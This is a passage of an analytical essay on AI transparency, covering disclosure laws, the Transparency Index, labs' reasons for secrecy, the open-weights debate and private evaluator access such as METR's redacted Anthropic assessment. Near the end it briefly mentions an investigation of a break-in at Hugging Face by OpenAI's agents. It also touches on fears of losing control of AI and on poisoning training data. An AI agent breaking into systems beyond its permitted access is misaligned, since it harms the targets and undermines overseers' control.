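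Most of the other documentation the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers. Bommasani helped write its Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way to comply, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing more. Mistral signed the whole Code and scored 18, though the Code appeared too late to affect the 2025 scores much. Public bodies can still use the Code. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, assesses models' documentation against the Code's requirements.

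California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. This is much less than the Index requires. OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4's licensed data, which scored 0 on the Index, would cover AB 2013's item on bought or licensed data.

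SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish. The law overlaps with several of the Index's indicators on risk and accountability, where frontier labs already did comparatively well.

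None of these laws requires a company to tell the public what it pays its data workers, how far its benchmark tests overlap with its training data, or how many people use its model and for what. They also require little public disclosure of computing power and energy use, although the AI Act requires companies to document both for regulators. In the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training runs used. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) pointed out in December that the companies already know this figure and could publish it immediately. She quoted recent promises of openness from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which earned any points for computing power in the 2025 Index.

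## The labs' reasons for withholding, and how Liang's replies hold up

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, gave the company's reasons for secrecy in two interviews published on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. He was answering critics in general, and neither article mentions Liang.

### Competition

Sutskever told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He applied this reasoning to the data as well, telling Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason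 it withheld the number of parameters.

The argument has some force because choosing data and designs takes many expensive experiments, and a rival who can read the results doesn't have to repeat them. Marin's 32B run, for example, recovered after the team adopted a technique that other labs had published. Liang values this kind of reuse in open science, but it could help rivals catch up with a leading company.

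Liang doesn't dispute the motive, which he called "very natural" in 2023. According to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), he, Kevin Klyman and their colleagues on the Transparency Index replied that the ten developers together met 82 of the 100 criteria, though no single company came close. Each company could therefore have met dozens more criteria by copying what its competitors disclosed.

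That doesn't necessarily follow, because each developer may have published what was safe to share and withheld what it did best. A lab with ordinary hardware and unusually good data might describe only the hardware, and a lab with the opposite strengths might describe only the data. Neither could publish both without giving away its own advantage. The ten models also included BLOOMZ, which came from a research project with no commercial lead to protect.

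The argument works better for particular items. A competitor learns almost nothing about building a model from the hourly pay of data workers, or from a count of how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice. Usage data does have commercial value. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped refine GPT-4. But most of that value is in the conversations, and a company can publish totals without releasing them. DeepSeek is a useful counterexample on computing power, since it competes with the frontier labs and still disclosed more than they did. It also releases its weights, though, so it had less to protect.

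A company that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none back. This is a better argument for a common rule than for secrecy, because a rule would let each company learn from the others. The Index recommended that policymakers define precise requirements and that large customers press for disclosure when they negotiate contracts, together if necessary. The leading company would still lose the most from a common rule, so it is unlikely to ask for one.

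Secrecy also seems to spread. In The Stanford Daily's *The price of competition?* (2023), Klyman said that OpenAI's lack of transparency had contributed to a shift across the industry, and that companies such as Google shared more information in the 2010s. Liang was more hopeful that autumn, telling VentureBeat (2023) that the first Index was "kind of a pop quiz" and that pressure would bring improvement over the next few months. Scores rose in 2024, but OpenAI and Meta still disclosed less about their 2025 models.

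### Fear of lawsuits

Liang told Air Street Press that companies also keep their data secret because they fear lawsuits, a reason they mention less often. When Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one of OpenAI's reasons, Sutskever answered that data is technology. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that its data contained no pirated material. The Stanford Daily gave Liang's explanation some support when it reported that some of the companies' objections to the Index came from a fear of lawsuits.

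The risk of copyright lawsuits helps explain why labs keep secrets, but it is a weaker justification for doing so. If a company copied books illegally, its silence protects it from the people it wronged. The best defence of secrecy is that, while the law remains unsettled, even a company that acted lawfully may have to spend heavily to prove it.

Disclosure could also make website owners more protective of their data. Liang said that owners had restricted 5–7% of previously available training data in a single year, and 20–33% of the data from valuable sources such as news sites. If owners knew which companies used their pages, more would probably block everyone. Frontier labs can buy licences, but Marin, which relies on open datasets, would find that much harder.

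### Safety and open weights

Sutskever admitted to Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", which weakens safety as an explanation for what OpenAI withheld in 2023. He argued that future models would be so powerful that anyone who wanted to could easily use them to do great harm, so it made no sense to give them away. He said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness, and that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

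Three years later OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter, dated 24 July, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. They include Google, Meta, Liang's company Together AI, and Open Athena, which employs Marin's engineers. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose performance approached that of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

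Signing the letter required little of OpenAI and Google. It doesn't commit anyone to releasing weights, and although it calls for public investment in shared datasets, it doesn't ask developers to disclose what is in their own.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter's date. He was answering the signatories and people who accused the company of protecting its business, and was not responding to Liang. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

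Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he thought releasing model weights was irrelevant to that risk. His second worry was that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could be riskier in this respect, because developers can hardly monitor or restrict a model that others run themselves, and can never withdraw it. The letter's signatories argued that wide access helps defenders. Amodei answered that in biology it might instead favor attackers, who might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenders would need years to respond.

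He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban. He also wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so these last two measures could leave the public with fewer good ones even without a ban.

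### The marginal-risk test

Liang's most careful answer to the safety argument is a paper he wrote with 24 others, two years before Amodei's statement. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for judging whether open weights add to a danger. They tried the steps on software that automatically finds security flaws:

1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or states could use a model to search programs for weaknesses.
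2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers need only one weakness, while defenders must deal with all of them. Attackers already had free tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.
3. Examine the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders to report them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. They also doubted that a closed developer could reliably spot misuse, since attackers and defenders make similar requests.
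5. Ask how easily defenders could meet any new risk. They can use the models too, and Google already used them to help explain what malicious software does.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would invest in the best tools and keep better access to them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the added risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to find. So the test doesn't automatically favour open release. It also doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

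Liang had reasonable grounds for telling Air Street Press that autumn that there was "little compelling evidence" of added risk for most kinds of misuse. In a post with four of his co-authors, he had described an MIT study that found open models could help people create pandemic pathogens. The study had not compared the models with an ordinary web search. Kapoor and colleagues noted that when RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better.

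That view has held up worst on hacking. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote of the "dramatic cyber hacking capabilities" of Mythos, the model Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Anthropic at first restricted it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Mythos's abilities make the assumption in step six, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, look much weaker. They don't by themselves show that open models add to the danger, because Mythos is closed.

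The restricted release also gave defenders the better access that Kapoor and colleagues had assumed they would have. A developer that publishes weights on the first day can't give defenders that advantage. The advantage lasts only until open models catch up, and Amodei wrote that distillation can bring the Chinese frontier "to within a few months" of the American one. Defenders may have only those few months to fix their software before anyone can download a comparable model.

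None of this proves that criminals have done more damage with open models than they could have done with closed ones, which is the question in step four. But that evidence may arrive only after a release, when the developer can no longer take back the weights. The obvious remedy is to test models before release. Amodei's and Liang's positions on this are closer than the quarrel over the letter suggests. Amodei wrote that testing should decide whether open models are riskier, and in 2022 Liang and his co-authors wanted models to meet a safety standard before wider release.

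Liang also told Air Street Press that people who believe the most catastrophic predictions "just shouldn't build models at all". This doesn't answer those who fear losing control of AI but might accept closed models because a company or government could still shut them down, which nobody can do to millions of downloaded copies. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their paper as speculative. By July 2026 it was harder to leave out: Willison reported that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Sutskever and Amodei, had asked the US government to support an international effort to prepare ways of slowing automated AI development.

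### Disclosing facts without releasing weights

These dangers come mostly from the weights, but Liang mostly wants companies to disclose other information, such as the hourly pay of the people who labelled GPT-4's data, electricity use, and the licence status of datasets. Those details would not help anyone attack a hospital's network.

Sutskever had a better case for withholding detailed training methods. He told Kahn that as models became more capable, safety would require limits on information about how companies made them. Someone who knew these methods in full could train a powerful model without safeguards. They would also need an enormous amount of computing power, but the governments Amodei worries about most have it.

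Data falls in between. A complete list of the websites a lab trains on might help someone plant harmful text in the next model's training data. A summary of sources and licences would reveal much less, but copyright owners and researchers could still learn a good deal from it.

Releasing weights doesn't supply this information anyway. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a developer can release them without disclosing its data sources, working conditions, energy use or how it enforces its rules. Closed labs are better placed to inform the public about usage, because a developer cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that companies hosting their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy. Several leading companies had made significant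 progress in publishing such information. None had published research on the abuse of data workers or on how companies source their labour, an omission that safety concerns can't explain.

### Letting outsiders look in private

A company can also accept that outsiders should check its work and still refuse to publish the details. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI committed to independent auditing and promised to share details with third parties. Gizmodo's *You don’t want to know how the sausage gets made* (2023) predicted that the public would probably never see those outsiders' full findings.

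At its best, private access lets an expert examine things that no company would publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

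METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding is of great public interest, and outsiders could hardly have reached it with confidence from published information. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

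The public evidence is less decisive. METR's main published measure, based on benchmark scores, shows progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR that the stronger case exists.

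Anthropic's August risk report gives a rare look at what the public can miss. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public version with what METR had disclosed about the private one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public statement was defensible but left out this important uncertainty. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

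Private access evidently did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such access also does not always lead to heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

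The November arrangement had the same weakness as the review board that Liang and his co-authors proposed in 2022, because the company made the final decision. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss, but it could not overrule Anthropic.

Six weeks before the November assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Competitors find it hard, legally and socially, to share details privately, so publication is the main way one lab learns another's safety methods. It also involves scientists who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do. And it lets other people judge the evaluators, which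 makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepted that companies would need some redactions. She held up as an example METR's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. After that investigation, she thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. No one outside METR and Anthropic can claim to understand the evidence behind the November assessment that well.

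Her argument is close to Liang's, but it covers evidence about losing control of AI rather than wages or copyright. Partnership on AI warned more broadly that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information "behind closed doors", and that private disclosure alone cannot create trust or accountability. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but does not know how often models cause harm.

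Anthropic's reason for redacting is harder to dismiss than OpenAI's was in 2023. If the danger is that AI development is speeding up, publishing what speeds it up could make the danger worse. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the same facts from its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided any particular redaction. Either way, Liang's claim that there is no trade-off between openness and safety doesn't fit this case.

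Mowshowitz regretted the redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the evidence without handing it to other labs. That would make Anthropic somewhat more accountable, but other scientists still could not check the evidence.
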